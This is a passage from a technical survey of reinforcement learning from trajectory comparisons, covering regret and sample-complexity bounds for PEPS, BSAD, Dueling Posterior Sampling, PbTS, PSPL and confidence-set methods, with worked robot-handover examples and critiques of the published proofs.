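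Xu and colleagues tuned PEPS but ran the baselines with default settings, which favours PEPS. The baselines were also designed for low regret rather than a good final policy. The experiments do not test the guarantee, because eight episodes per state allow only about four comparisons per state, while the bounds require thousands, and the tested version used Q-learning instead of EULER for speed. In the random MDPs, an almost perfect evaluator may also violate Assumption 1, so the theorem may not apply to PEPS's good results there.

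### Comparing batches and stopping early

Zhang, Wei and Ying (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, keep the backward search but remove Assumption 1. Their algorithm, Batched Sequential Action Dueling (BSAD), collects a batch of M runs for each action, and the evaluator compares the batches by average score, as in Sign-SZPO. They assume the evaluator's answer is always correct.

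In the environment used to test BSAD, one action earns 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise slightly less than 1, while the other always earns 1. The first action has the higher average, but when batches are small it wins exactly when its batch contains at least one 10. For batch size M, the probability of this is 1 − 0.9^M, which is 10% for M = 1, 34% for M = 4 and 52% for M = 7. BSAD settled on a worse policy with M = 2 and M = 4, and found the best one with larger batches. A batch size of order D²/Δ² is always enough, where D is the largest possible score and Δ is the smallest difference in value between the best action and any other action in the same state, so the agent needs some idea of Δ before it starts.

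BSAD moves back a step as soon as the best action is clear in every state of the current step. With high probability it returns exactly the best policy, after a number of episodes of order

SA³H³D² log(1/δ) / (Δ²p²),

where p is the highest probability of reaching the hardest-to-reach state. Easy problems finish quickly, and the bound grows only linearly with S. However, BSAD can't ignore rare states as PEPS does. If the agent can reach some state at most once in a hundred episodes, the factor 1/p² is 10,000, even if the choice of action there hardly affects the average score.

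Zhang and colleagues also bound the regret of an agent that runs BSAD with δ = 1/T and then follows the resulting policy for the remaining episodes. The bound grows like log T, much more slowly than √T, but its constant contains 1/(Δ²p²) and can be arbitrarily large, depending on the environment. If two actions are nearly equal, the agent may not finish exploring within a realistic number of episodes.

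### Large state spaces and losses during learning

All these algorithms solve a separate bandit problem in every state, so the agent can't use what it learns in one state to choose an action in a similar one. If six coordinates describe the handover and each has ten possible values, there are a million states. With H = 10, six actions and ε = 0.1, the formula H²SA/ε² gives 60 billion comparisons before constant factors. Xu and colleagues leave problems too large for a separate entry per state to future work.

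The evaluator also has to judge partial trajectories. These come from real runs, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to compare attempts that start from the same state. But some scores, such as the one that penalizes repeated jolts, make sense only for a whole episode. An evaluator who sees only the last three steps can't tell how bad a jolt in those steps is.

PEPS explores without regard to how well it performs. It steers towards every state that it can reach often enough, including those in which the cup is already slipping, and returns until it has compared the actions there. If the agent commits to the learned policy afterwards, the regret bound grows like T^(2/3) with equal episodes and T^(3/4) with equal accuracy. Xu and colleagues name finite-time regret guarantees as another open problem.

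## What does posterior sampling achieve with comparisons?

Unlike PEPS, posterior sampling steers the agent away from states that good policies are unlikely to visit. The agent maintains a posterior, a probability distribution over possible environments and reward functions. Before each episode, it draws one environment and one reward function at random from the posterior and follows the policy that would be best if both were correct. The draws and the resulting policies vary widely at first, then become more alike as the agent gathers evidence.

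In 2013, Osband, Russo and Van Roy applied this idea to learning from rewards, with an algorithm called PSRL. Novoseller and colleagues adapted it to comparisons in Dueling Posterior Sampling (DPS). The main new difficulty is credit assignment, working out which states and actions in a trajectory led to the evaluator's answer.

### One episode of Dueling Posterior Sampling

In each episode, the agent:

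1. draws two sets of transition probabilities and two sets of rewards from the posterior, independently of each other;
2. computes the best policy for each draw by value iteration, which works backwards from the last step and finds the best action in every state;
3. runs each policy once and asks for one comparison;
4. updates the posterior.

Both policies are plausible candidates for the best one, so neither run is purely for exploration. Once the posterior is narrow, the two draws usually lead to the same policy.

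Transitions are easy to learn because the agent observes them. For each state and action, it keeps a Dirichlet distribution whose parameters work like counts of the next states. Suppose the handover robot can be far from the person or near, and the prior counts for moving fast from far are 1 and 1. If that action takes the robot near once, the counts become 1 and 2, and the mean estimate of the probability of getting near rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

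For the rewards, DPS uses Bayesian linear regression. Let xₜ be the number of times τₜ visits each state-action pair minus the number of times τₜ′ visits it, so xₜ has SA entries. Let yₜ be ½ if the evaluator prefers τₜ and −½ otherwise. Novoseller and colleagues choose the unit of reward so that the slope of their linear link is 1. The average of yₜ is then exactly r·xₜ, where r is the list of unknown rewards. The estimate before episode t is

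r̂ₜ = Mₜ⁻¹ Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, with Mₜ = I + Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

where both sums run over the earlier episodes. The identity matrix I comes from the prior and pulls the estimates towards zero. (The paper also allows larger multiples of it.) The agent draws its rewards from a Gaussian distribution with mean r̂ₜ and covariance wₜ²Mₜ⁻¹. The factor wₜ = √(2 log(√det Mₜ / δ)) + B widens the distribution enough to cover the true rewards with probability 1 − δ, where B is an upper limit on the length of r as a vector.

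In an example with two-step episodes, the robot first moves fast or slowly towards the person, then either lets go of the cup at once or waits for the person to grip it. The evaluator prefers "slow, wait" to "fast, let go" in the first comparison and to "fast, wait" in the second.

| State and action | x₁ | Estimate after one answer | x₂ | Estimate after two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| far, move fast | −1 | −0.10 | −1 | −0.18 |
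| far, move slowly | 1 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.18 |
| near, let go at once | −1 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.05 |
| near, wait for grip | 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 |

The first answer doesn't show which action mattered, so the regression divides the credit equally. Here M₂⁻¹ = I − x₁x₁ᵀ/5, which gives r̂₂ = x₁/10. The second pair of trajectories differs only in speed, and the fast run loses, so most of the blame shifts from letting go to moving fast. If the fast run had won, the estimate for letting go would have dropped to −0.23 and the one for moving fast would have risen to 0.09.

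The covariance measures the remaining uncertainty. Leaving out the factor w², the first answer cuts the variance of the predicted difference between the two trajectories from 4 to 0.8, but the variance of each single reward only from 1 to 0.8. A draw with a very negative reward for the fast movement will therefore tend to have a less negative reward for letting go. With δ = 0.1 and B = 0.5, w is about 3 after one answer, so each drawn reward has a standard deviation of about 2.7 around an estimate of ±0.1, and the agent is still choosing almost at random.

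### Why the agent settles on the best policy

The regret proof starts by showing that DPS is consistent, meaning that the probability of playing the best policy approaches 1.

To learn the transitions, the agent only needs to keep trying every action in every state it can reach. If it stopped trying some action, it would get no more evidence about that action's reward, so the posterior for that reward would stay wide. Each later episode would then have at least some fixed positive probability of drawing a reward high enough for value iteration to produce a policy that leads to that action, so the agent would eventually try it again.

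The rewards need a similar argument about combinations of state-action pairs. If the agent's uncertainty about the combination it knows least did not shrink, the two independent draws would disagree strongly about that combination in a fixed fraction of episodes, with a very high reward under one draw and a very low reward under the other. The two policies would then have opposite goals, so their trajectories would differ in that combination and the comparison would be informative. The evidence about every such combination therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of episodes, while wₜ² grows only logarithmically.

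Some combinations of rewards stay uncertain no matter how many comparisons are made. Every trajectory has H steps, so the entries of xₜ always sum to zero and no answer gives information about the average reward. This uncertainty is harmless because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best.

### Why the usual bandit proofs fail

Consistency does not determine how fast the regret grows. For linear bandits, where an arm's reward is linear in known features, the standard proofs bound the regret of each choice by the agent's uncertainty about the chosen arm's reward. Observing that reward reduces the uncertainty, so the total regret over T rounds grows at most like √T.

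With comparisons, the agent incurs regret on both trajectories but learns only from their difference. If the two runs produce the same trajectory, xₜ is zero and Mₜ doesn't change. Even when the trajectories differ, the squared uncertainty about a single trajectory's score in the robot example always includes H²/(SA) = 4/4 = 1 from the average reward, before multiplying by w². The sum that the standard proofs keep small would therefore grow by at least 1 in every episode.

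One solution is to choose two policies based on how much they differ, as algorithms for known transitions do. Novoseller and colleagues instead use a method that Russo and Van Roy developed for bandits, which relates the agent's losses directly to what it learns about the best policy.

### The information ratio

Suppose for now that the opponent's policies come from a fixed distribution, and count only the shortfall of the policy that DPS chooses. The information ratio in episode t is

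Γₜ = (expected shortfall in episode t)² / (information gained in episode t about which policy is best).

The linear link matters in the numerator because it makes the opponent's score cancel out. If the agent had played π⋆ instead, the average answer would have risen by exactly the difference between π⋆'s score and the score of the policy it played, so the shortfall can be expressed in terms of answers.

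When the transitions are known, Γₜ is at most SA/2. The proof uses the fact that posterior sampling plays each policy with the posterior probability that it is the best one. There are up to A^(SH) deterministic policies, but their average answers all depend on the same SA rewards, so an answer about one policy also gives information about others. The bound therefore depends on the number of rewards rather than the number of policies.

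A limit on Γₜ means that the agent can lose a lot only when it also learns a lot, and there is only so much to learn. Identifying one of A^(SH) policies takes at most SH log A units of information (with natural logarithms). For S = 10, A = 5 and H = 10, that is about 161 units, and Γₜ is at most 25. An episode with an expected shortfall of ½, the largest possible on this scale, must then yield at least 0.25/25 = 0.01 units, so there can be at most about 16,000 such episodes. In general, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

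total shortfall ≤ √(SA/2 × T × SH log A) = S√(AHT log A / 2).

In DPS the opponent is also learning. By consistency, both policies converge to π⋆ and the information gained also converges, so the bound of SA/2 on the ratio still holds in the long run. Adding the two policies' shortfalls gives the main theorem: with probability 1 − δ, the Bayesian regret grows asymptotically at the rate S√(2AN log A), where N counts actions. (The paper defines regret over both policies' actions, but this constant is right only if N counts one policy's actions, so that N = HT.) The averaged score regret therefore grows like S√(AHT log A / 2).

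### What the theorem leaves out

The bound holds only asymptotically. While the agent is still learning the transitions, the information ratio can be larger than SA/2, and the proof treats the regret from that period as a constant without bounding its size. Novoseller and colleagues argue that this matters little in practice, since the agent sees every transition but gets only one bit about rewards per pair of trajectories. That is plausible in an environment that is easy to move around in, but less convincing where the agent needs a long run of correct actions to reach the important states. If the transitions are known and the opponent's distribution is fixed, the bound holds from the first episode.

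The DPS bound also depends on the unit of reward. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the slope of a linear link is at most 1/(2H), so converting the bound to this scale multiplies it by at least 2H. It then has the same form as the bound for PSRL, HS√(AN) up to logarithmic factors, although PSRL receives every reward. However, the DPS bound leaves out the regret from learning the transitions, which the PSRL bound includes, so the match doesn't show that comparisons are as good as rewards.

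The proof's consistency argument uses the Gaussian distribution widened by wₜ, but its argument about information assumes draws from the exact posterior. With one-bit answers, the exact posterior isn't Gaussian. The linear link also requires score differences to stay between −½ and ½, which a Gaussian can't guarantee. Novoseller and colleagues conjecture that their method extends to other consistent ways of assigning credit, and point to existing work on the information ratio for logistic bandits.

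### How DPS performed

Novoseller and colleagues ran DPS 100 times in each of three simulated tasks. In RiverSwim, which has six states and two actions, a small reward is easy to find, but the best policy keeps heading for a distant goal. The second task used random MDPs with ten states and five actions. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and loses 1 point per step for up to 500 steps. The simulated evaluator used either a logistic link at one of four noise levels or a very noisy linear link.

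They compared DPS with PSRL, which received the true reward at every step, and with EPMC, which has no posterior and explores by taking random actions with a fixed probability. DPS clearly outperformed EPMC and was competitive with PSRL. EPMC is a weak opponent in a test of reward earned during learning, because it never stops taking random actions. The comparison with PSRL is more impressive, though these are small problems. (DPS is the posterior-sampling baseline that PEPS later outperformed.)

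In RiverSwim, most versions of DPS did better with moderate noise than with an almost perfect evaluator. Novoseller and colleagues explain that nearly noiseless answers made it harder to escape the small, easy reward. They also replaced linear regression with two models based on Gaussian processes, which are distributions over functions. These models often performed best, although the regret theorem does not cover them.

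### A regret bound after finitely many episodes

Wu and Sun prove a Bayesian regret bound that holds for any number of episodes, and extend posterior sampling to nonlinear models and links. Their algorithm, Preference-based Thompson Sampling (PbTS), starts from a known prior over transition models and reward functions, each from any class. It makes one posterior draw per episode instead of two, and compares the resulting policy πₜ with the previous episode's policy, πₜ₋₁. It queries a comparison only when the score difference between the two trajectories varies by more than a threshold ε, on average, between reward functions drawn from the posterior.

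Using the previous policy as the opponent simplifies the accounting, since each policy appears once on each side and the total regret is about twice the regret of πₜ alone. The opponent also helps with the problem that defeated the bandit proofs. Given the data so far, the drawn model and the true one have the same distribution. The best policy's true score is therefore equal, on average, to the score that the drawn model predicts for πₜ. This means that the expected shortfall of πₜ is the amount by which the drawn model overrates it, and this amount has two parts:

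- the error from using the drawn transitions instead of the true ones;
- the error in the drawn rewards, with the true transitions.

Comparisons can't control the second part directly, because they say nothing about the level of a single policy's score. But πₜ₋₁ was fixed before the new draw, so the drawn rewards overrate it by zero on average. Subtracting its error changes nothing in expectation, and leaves only the error in the difference between πₜ and πₜ₋₁, which is what the answers teach. (The same cancellation works for an opponent drawn independently from the exact posterior.)

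The resulting bound on the unhalved regret, up to logarithmic factors, is

εT + H² · dim(P) · √(T·ι(P)) + κ · dim(R) · √(T·ι(R)).

Here P is the class of transition models, and R is the class of functions that give the difference in score between two trajectories. The term ι is roughly the logarithm of the number of models in the class. The eluder dimension, dim, is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which, for each input, some pair of functions in the class nearly agrees on all earlier inputs but differs noticeably on that one. For linear functions of d features, both ι and the eluder dimension are about d.

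If each state-action pair has its own reward, d = SA and the last term is about κ(SA)^(3/2)√T. The DPS rate, converted to the same unit of reward, is about κS√(AHT log A), which is smaller unless H is large. However, the PbTS guarantee holds for finite T and accounts for learning the transitions. The factor κ can still make the bound useless in practice, since it is about 22,000 for a Bradley-Terry evaluator and scores up to 10.

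The number of questions is at most about κ² · ι(R) · dim(R)/ε², where dim(R) is here a slightly larger version of the eluder dimension. For example, if T is one million episodes and we ignore the other factors, setting ε = T^(−1/2) = 0.001 gives regret of order 1,000 but lets the agent ask in every episode. Setting ε = T^(−1/4), about 0.03, reduces the number of questions to around 1,000 but raises the regret to order 32,000. A known lower bound for dueling bandits with side information shows that these powers of T are the best possible.

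Computing the posterior is the computationally demanding step. Nonlinear models usually have no exact formula for it, so Wu and Sun suggest bootstrapping, which approximates a posterior draw by fitting a model to randomly reweighted data. PbTS also works when a score is not a sum over steps, but then finding the best policy for a draw may be intractable.

### Starting from old comparisons

Developers often have comparison data before the agent starts learning. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses such data to form the initial posterior. Its algorithm, Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL), then follows the same steps as DPS, with two draws and one comparison per episode, but uses a Bradley-Terry link. After T episodes, it returns the best policy for the most probable model. The aim is low simple regret, which is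 the expected shortfall of this final policy.

Two parameters describe the rater who made the old comparisons. The rater's deliberateness β multiplies score differences inside the link function, so a rater with β = 0 answers at random and one with a very large β always picks the trajectory they score higher. The rater's knowledge λ determines how close those scores are to the true ones, because the rater's weight on each feature has a random error with standard deviation 1/λ.

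From n old comparisons, the proof builds a rough policy. For each state and step, it counts how often each action appeared in a preferred trajectory, subtracts how often it appeared in a rejected one, and picks the action with the highest result. If γ is an upper limit on the probability that the rater prefers the worse trajectory, the paper bounds the probability that this rough policy isn't optimal by

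δ₂ = 2exp(−n(1 + γ)²) + exp(−n(1 − γ)³/4).

The simple regret bound is then of order √(δ₂S²AH³/T), up to logarithmic factors, so better old data lower it through the factor √δ₂. With 100 comparisons, this factor is about 0.002 for γ = 0.2, 0.21 for γ = 0.5, and 0.90 for γ = 0.8.

The effect of knowledge on γ needs a correction. The published formula has a wrong sign, which makes raters who know more appear less reliable. The steps before it in the proof give

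γ = exp(β(Fu/λ − Δ)) + 1/n, with u = √(2 log(2n√d)),

where F limits the size of a trajectory's features and Δ is the smallest true score difference within any old pair. Deliberateness therefore helps only if λ is greater than Fu/Δ. Below that, a more deliberate rater just applies the wrong scores more consistently. With d = 50, n = 1,000, F = 10 and Δ = 0.1, λ has to be above about 440, which is a lot to ask of a person.

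The theorem has more serious problems. Nothing in δ₂ measures whether the old trajectories cover the relevant states and actions. If none of them includes the best first action, no number of comparisons between them can show that it is best, yet δ₂ still goes to zero as n grows. Agnihotri and colleagues say that poor coverage raises the error bound, but the formula has no term for it. For the part of the bound that shrinks with T, the proof limits the error in the transitions but omits the error in the rewards. A bound for learning from comparisons should get worse when new answers are noisier, but the rate √(S²AH³/T) doesn't depend on their noise. The proof therefore doesn't establish how fast PSPL learns rewards from new comparisons.

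The experiments support the algorithm better. Since the exact posterior is hard to compute, Agnihotri and colleagues used a bootstrapped version that keeps each new comparison with probability 0.75 and each old one with probability 0.6, adds noise to the prior, and fits a model to the result. In RiverSwim and Mountain Car, with 1,000 old comparisons, β = 10 and λ = 50, this version had lower regret than DPS and the algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues. Regret fell as β, λ or n increased. With the wrong β or λ, PSPL performed worse but still beat both baselines. The comparison with DPS is fairer because DPS also started from the old data, while the other baseline did not. Each result is an average of only five runs.

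Another experiment applied PSPL to image generation, using a public dataset of more than 500,000 human choices between pairs of images. Each trajectory was the 50-step process that turns noise into a picture. PSPL's final images scored higher than those of DPS, but the scores came from two automatic quality models, not people.

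## How is regret bounded when the transitions are known?

The regret bounds for posterior sampling hold only on average over a prior. Pacchiano and colleagues use confidence sets instead. Their agent keeps every policy that the evaluator's answers have not yet ruled out, and their bound holds with probability close to 1 in any environment that fits their model. In the simpler of their two algorithms, the agent knows the transition probabilities, so it can compute how any policy would behave and has to learn only what the evaluator wants.

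### Scores that depend on the whole trajectory

The agent has a feature map φ that turns each trajectory τ into a vector of d numbers. The score is linear, r(τ) = w⋆·φ(τ), where w⋆ is an unknown vector of d weights. The agent knows an upper bound W on the Euclidean length of w⋆ and an upper bound L on that of φ(τ). The answers follow the Bradley-Terry model.

*Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) studies the more restricted case in which the agent receives a score for each trajectory equal to the sum of its per-step rewards. Least squares can then recover the rewards.

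The earlier example of the two jolts shows why the best policy may need memory. Suppose a fast final movement gains 1 point but causes a jolt half the time, and the person ignores a single jolt but takes off 3 points for two. If the handover has been smooth so far, moving fast gains 1 point. If there has already been a jolt, moving fast loses half a point on average, even though the arm and the hand are in the same positions. Theorists call scores that depend on history non-Markovian.

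*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) had already proved regret bounds for scores of this kind when the evaluator labels each trajectory a success or a failure. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) extends the labels to several grades.

Memory makes it harder to find a good policy, but it doesn't complicate the formula for a policy's value. If φ(π) is the average of φ(τ) over the trajectories of π, then V(π) = w⋆·φ(π). The agent knows the transitions, so it can compute φ(π), and only the d weights in w⋆ are unknown.

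### Estimating the weights

Let xᵢ = φ(τᵢ) − φ(τᵢ′) be the difference in features in episode i, so the evaluator prefers τᵢ with probability σ(w⋆·xᵢ). The maximum-likelihood estimate ŵ is the weight vector that makes the answers so far most probable, with a penalty of λ/2 times its squared length. Setting the derivative to zero gives

g(ŵ) = Σᵢ oᵢxᵢ, where g(w) = Σᵢ σ(w·xᵢ)xᵢ + λw.

Apart from the penalty, the predicted wins must match the observed wins in every feature. If one side has won every comparison so far, the length of ŵ can exceed W. The agent therefore replaces ŵ with w̃, the vector of length at most W for which g(w̃) is closest to g(ŵ). This projection keeps the estimate in the region where the slope of σ is at least 1/κ, as the error bound requires.

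The accuracy of w̃ depends on the matrix

Mₜ = κλI + Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

which records how much evidence the agent has in each direction, as in Dueling Posterior Sampling. By the mean value theorem, g(w) − g(w′) = G(w − w′) for any two allowed weight vectors. The matrix G is λI plus the sum of the xᵢxᵢᵀ, each multiplied by a slope of σ. These slopes are at least 1/κ, so G is at least Mₜ/κ in every direction, and an error in g can produce an error up to κ times as large in the weights.

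At the true weights, the error in g is the accumulated noise in the answers, minus λw⋆:

g(ŵ) − g(w⋆) = Σᵢ (oᵢ − σ(w⋆·xᵢ))xᵢ − λw⋆.

Faury, Abeille and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Optimistic Algorithms for Logistic Bandits*, supply the bound on this noise. With probability at least 1 − δ, its size, measured with Mₜ⁻¹, never exceeds

βₜ = √λ·W + √(log(1/δ) + 2d log(1 + tL/(κλd))),

up to constants inside the logarithm. The projection can at most double the error, because w⋆ itself was one of the vectors it could have chosen. The true weights therefore lie in the ellipsoid

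(w − w̃ₜ)ᵀMₜ(w − w̃ₜ) ≤ (2κβₜ)².

This confidence set is narrow in directions that the agent has compared often and wide in the others.

### Choosing the two policies

With ordinary rewards, an optimistic agent plays the policy with the highest score that the confidence set allows. This approach fails when applied directly to comparisons. Pacchiano and colleagues point out that if the agent treats a pair of trajectories as a single item and maximizes the chance that the first one wins, it will run the best policy against the worst. Regret counts both policies, so it would grow in proportion to T.

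Their agent instead requires both policies to be plausible candidates for the best. For any two policies, define the width

uₜ(π, π′) = √[(φ(π) − φ(π′))ᵀ M̄ₜ⁻¹ (φ(π) − φ(π′))],

where M̄ₜ is built like Mₜ, but from the average features of the policies instead of the features of the sampled trajectories. For a suitable multiplier c, the estimated difference between the two policies' scores is off by at most c·uₜ(π, π′). A policy π remains a candidate if, for every rival π′,

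(φ(π) − φ(π′))·w̃ₜ + c·uₜ(π, π′) ≥ 0.

A policy is a candidate if no other policy beats it by more than the margin of error. The agent picks the pair of candidates with the largest width, runs each policy once, and asks for a comparison. *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2020) introduced this rule for the one-step problem as Maximum-Informative-Pair and proved a regret bound of order d√T, about a factor of √d above the lower bound in the same paper.

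For an example with d = 2, let the features of a handover be its smoothness and its speed. The robot has three policies, and each always produces the same trajectory:

- careful, with features (1, 0);
- brisk, with features (0.6, 0.8);
- jerky, with features (−1, 0).

The true weights are (0.6, 0.5), so the scores are 0.60, 0.76 and −0.60, and brisk is best. Let W = L = 1 and M̄₁ = 4I, with c = 3 to keep the example short. Suppose careful beats jerky in the first two episodes.

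| Before episode | Ellipsoid half-lengths (smoothness, speed) | Careful–jerky | Brisk–jerky | Careful–brisk | Candidates | Pair chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50, 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.45 | all three | careful, jerky |
| 2 | 1.06, 1.50 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.42 | all three | careful, jerky |
| 3 | 0.87, 1.50 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.42 | careful, brisk | careful, brisk |

Careful and jerky differ only in smoothness, so the first two answers shrink the ellipsoid only in that direction. After the first answer, the estimated weights are (0.80, 0). Careful leads jerky by 1.6, which is less than the margin of error, 3 × 0.71 = 2.1. After the second answer, the estimate is slightly too long, and the projection shortens it to (1, 0). Careful now leads by 2, which is more than the new margin of 1.7, so jerky drops out.

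Before episode 3, the agent is most uncertain about brisk and jerky, but it no longer matters how bad jerky is. The agent compares careful with brisk, which differ mainly in speed. Whatever the answer, the width of that pair falls from 0.42 to 0.38, and the long axis of the ellipsoid shrinks from 1.50 to about 1.39 and tilts slightly.

The theorem requires a far larger multiplier c, in the hundreds for this example. The agent would then make on the order of 100,000 comparisons before dropping jerky.

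### Why the chosen pair limits the regret

The best policy always stays among the candidates. Its true lead over any rival is at least zero, and the estimate of that lead is off by at most c times the width, so π⋆ passes the test. Now take either of the two policies that the agent plays, and call it π. Its shortfall satisfies

V(π⋆) − V(π) ≤ (φ(π⋆) − φ(π))·w̃ₜ + c·uₜ(π⋆, π) ≤ 2c·uₜ(π⋆, π).

The first inequality accounts for the error in the estimated weights. The second holds because π is a candidate, so its estimated value is at most c·uₜ(π⋆, π) below that of π⋆. Since π⋆ is also a candidate and the agent chose the pair of candidates with the largest width, uₜ(π⋆, π) is at most uₜ, the width of the chosen pair. Each chosen policy's shortfall is therefore at most 2c·uₜ, and so is the average of the two shortfalls.

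The agent therefore loses a lot only when it is very uncertain about the pair it compares, and the comparison reduces that uncertainty. This solves the problem from the last section, where the usual bandit proofs failed because the agent's loss depended on the scores of single trajectories but the answers concerned only differences between scores.

It remains to add up the widths. Each episode adds the outer product of the chosen pair's feature difference to M̄ₜ, which multiplies the determinant of the matrix by 1 + uₜ². If κλ is at least 4L², the squared width is never more than 1, and then uₜ² ≤ 2 log(1 + uₜ²). Summing over episodes gives

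Σₜ uₜ² ≤ 2 log(det M̄_{T+1} / det M̄₁) ≤ 2d log(1 + T/d).

The last step uses the fact that a matrix with a given trace has its largest determinant when all its eigenvalues are equal. The resulting bound, called the elliptical potential lemma, limits the number of episodes in which the agent can be very uncertain. For d = 10 and a million episodes, the sum of the squared widths is at most about 230, so at most about 23,000 episodes can have a width above 0.1.

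By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the sum of the widths is at most √T times the square root of the sum of their squares. Therefore

Reg(T) ≤ 2c Σₜ uₜ ≤ 2c√(2dT log(1 + T/d)).

### Average features and sampled trajectories

The multiplier c has to connect two matrices, M̄ₜ and Mₜ. M̄ₜ records the average features of the policies, which the agent uses to choose among them, and Mₜ records the features of the trajectories that occurred, which the evaluator judges. The ellipsoid for the weights is defined with Mₜ, but the argument about widths requires the same accuracy measured with M̄ₜ.

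On average, the sampled trajectories provide at least as much information as the average feature difference between the policies. Suppose trajectories sampled from two policies differ by 1 in some feature one time in ten, and by 0 the rest of the time. The average difference is 0.1, so M̄ₜ grows by 0.1² = 0.01 in that direction. The average squared difference is 0.1, so Mₜ grows by 0.1 on average.

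Bad luck can still make the sampled differences smaller than expected for a while. Pacchiano and colleagues use a concentration inequality to limit this in one direction, then extend it to all directions by covering the unit sphere with about (1 + 2T)^d closely spaced points. They conclude that, with high probability,

M̄_T ≤ 2M_T + 84L²d log((1 + 2T)/δ)·I

in every direction. Since w̃ₜ and w⋆ both have length at most W, they are at most 2W apart, so the extra term adds at most α = 20WL√(d log(T(1 + 2T)/δ)) to the error. A valid multiplier is then c = 2√2·κβ_T + α.

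(The published algorithm uses 2κβₜ + α, which is too small for this argument, and allows κλ to be as small as L, which does not always keep the widths below 1. Correcting both changes constants but not the rate of growth.)

### Covering policies that remember

A policy with memory can choose a different action after every possible history. With only two states, two actions and ten steps, it has to choose an action at 699,050 histories, so there are 2^699,050 deterministic policies. A guarantee for many policies at once usually relies on a union bound, which adds up their failure probabilities. The squared margin of error would then grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of policies, which is about 480,000 here.

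When the transitions are known, the proof needs no union bound over policies. Once w⋆ is in the ellipsoid, the error for every pair of policies, with or without memory, is at most c times that pair's width. The agent is uncertain about d weights, however many policies it chooses from. The cover of the unit sphere adds only a term of order d log T to the squared error.

If the agent also has to estimate the transitions, each policy has its own prediction error, and a covering argument becomes necessary. Chatterji and colleagues replace the true transitions with the estimated ones a step at a time. At each step, the error depends on the policy only through a list of S numbers, which are the expected final scores from each possible next state, given the history. If scores lie between −η and η, rounding each number to a grid of spacing ε/(2H) leaves at most about (4ηH/ε)^S different lists. A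 union bound over these lists, the histories and the steps puts

H log(SAH) + S log(4ηH/ε)

in place of the logarithm of the number of policies. In the example with ten steps, with η = 1 and ε = 0.001, this is about 58 instead of 480,000. Two policies with very different memories count as the same at a given step if they lead to nearly the same expected scores from there.

### What the bound contains

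Pacchiano and colleagues state their result as Õ(SHd√T), where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are left out. The S in this formula is the limit on the length of w⋆, called W here, and not the number of states. Neither the number of states nor the number of actions appears in the bound. The factors arise as follows:

- √T comes from adding up the widths;
- one factor of √d comes from the elliptical potential lemma, and another from the error in estimating d weights;
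- W comes from α, the cost of judging sampled trajectories instead of averages;
- H also comes from α, through L, because the features of a trajectory can be H times as long as those of a single step.

The formula treats κ as a constant. With κ included, the bound is of order (κ + WL)d√T, because κ multiplies βₜ, which is of order √d. A remark in the paper gives the dependence on κ as √κ, but this leaves out the noise in the answers, which κ multiplies directly.

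The omission matters when scores are large. If W = 1, H = 5 and each step's features have length at most 1, WH is only 5, but score differences can reach 2WL = 10, where κ is about 22,000. The bound is then not useful until T is in the hundreds of millions, even if d = 1 and we ignore constants and logarithms.

Some of this may come from the proof, which assumes that every comparison is as uninformative as the most lopsided one possible, whereas two trajectories with similar scores give a slope near ¼. For logistic bandits, in which the agent sees a success or failure for each arm it tries, Faury and colleagues replaced a regret bound of order κ√T with one in which κ affects only a lower-order term. *Instance-Wise Minimax-Optimal Algorithms for Logistic Bandits* (Abeille, Faury and Calauzènes, 2020) improved this to d√(T/κ) in favourable cases and proved a matching lower bound, so a large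 κ can reduce regret in those cases.

These results don't carry over directly. They measure regret in success probabilities rather than scores, and those probabilities hardly change where the curve is flat. With random transitions, two equally good policies can also keep producing trajectories with very different scores, so comparisons may stay uninformative even after the agent has found good policies.

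### The search over policies

The theorem limits how many bad episodes the agent needs, but not how long it computes between them. To find the candidates, the agent must test each policy against every other. It must then find the two candidates that are furthest apart, and maximizing a distance is harder than ordinary planning, which maximizes a sum of rewards. Listing the policies is infeasible even in the two-state example.

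The projection may also be intractable, as Chatterji and colleagues note, because it is not a convex optimization problem. They avoid it by using a later error bound that applies directly to ŵ, but choosing an optimistic policy can still be hard in their setting. They give an efficient version for success labels, but it requires features that are sums over steps and an environment in which the agent can explore every direction of the feature space. Its regret bound grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T because the agent continues to use some episodes only for exploration.

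## What does it cost to learn the transitions as well?

When the agent knows the transition probabilities, it can compute a policy's average features φ(π) before running it. A real robot usually can't, because it doesn't know things like how often a fast final movement makes the cup slip. It has to estimate φ(π) from the trajectories it has seen. A good policy can then look bad because the robot has misjudged either what the person wants or what the policy would do. Pacchiano and colleagues' second algorithm allows for both errors, and Chen and colleagues extend the approach to state spaces too large to list.

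### Errors in a policy's expected features

The agent estimates each transition probability by how often that transition has occurred so far. In this estimated model, π has average features φ̂ₜ(π).

The estimates are worst in states that the agent has rarely visited. Let Nₜ(s, a) be the number of times it has taken action a in state s. Pacchiano and colleagues give each state-action pair an allowance for error, known as a bonus:

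ξₜ(s, a) = min(2η, 4η√(U/Nₜ(s, a))), with U = H log(SA) + log(6 log Nₜ(s, a)/δ).

Here η is a small multiple of WL, the largest possible score. With S = 20, A = 5, H = 10 and δ = 0.05, U is about 53. The bonus for a state-action pair stays at its maximum of 2η until the agent has tried the pair about 210 times. After 10,000 tries, it is still 0.29η.

The bonus of a policy, Bₜ(π), is the average total of ξₜ over the first H − 1 steps of its trajectories in the estimated model. This is enough because we can replace the estimated transitions with the true ones one step at a time, as in the covering argument of Chatterji and colleagues. Each replacement changes the predicted score by the error at one state-action pair, which ξₜ limits. Rare states therefore matter only in proportion to how often the policy reaches them. If a policy reaches a barely explored pair with probability 0.01, that pair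 adds at most 0.02η to its bonus.

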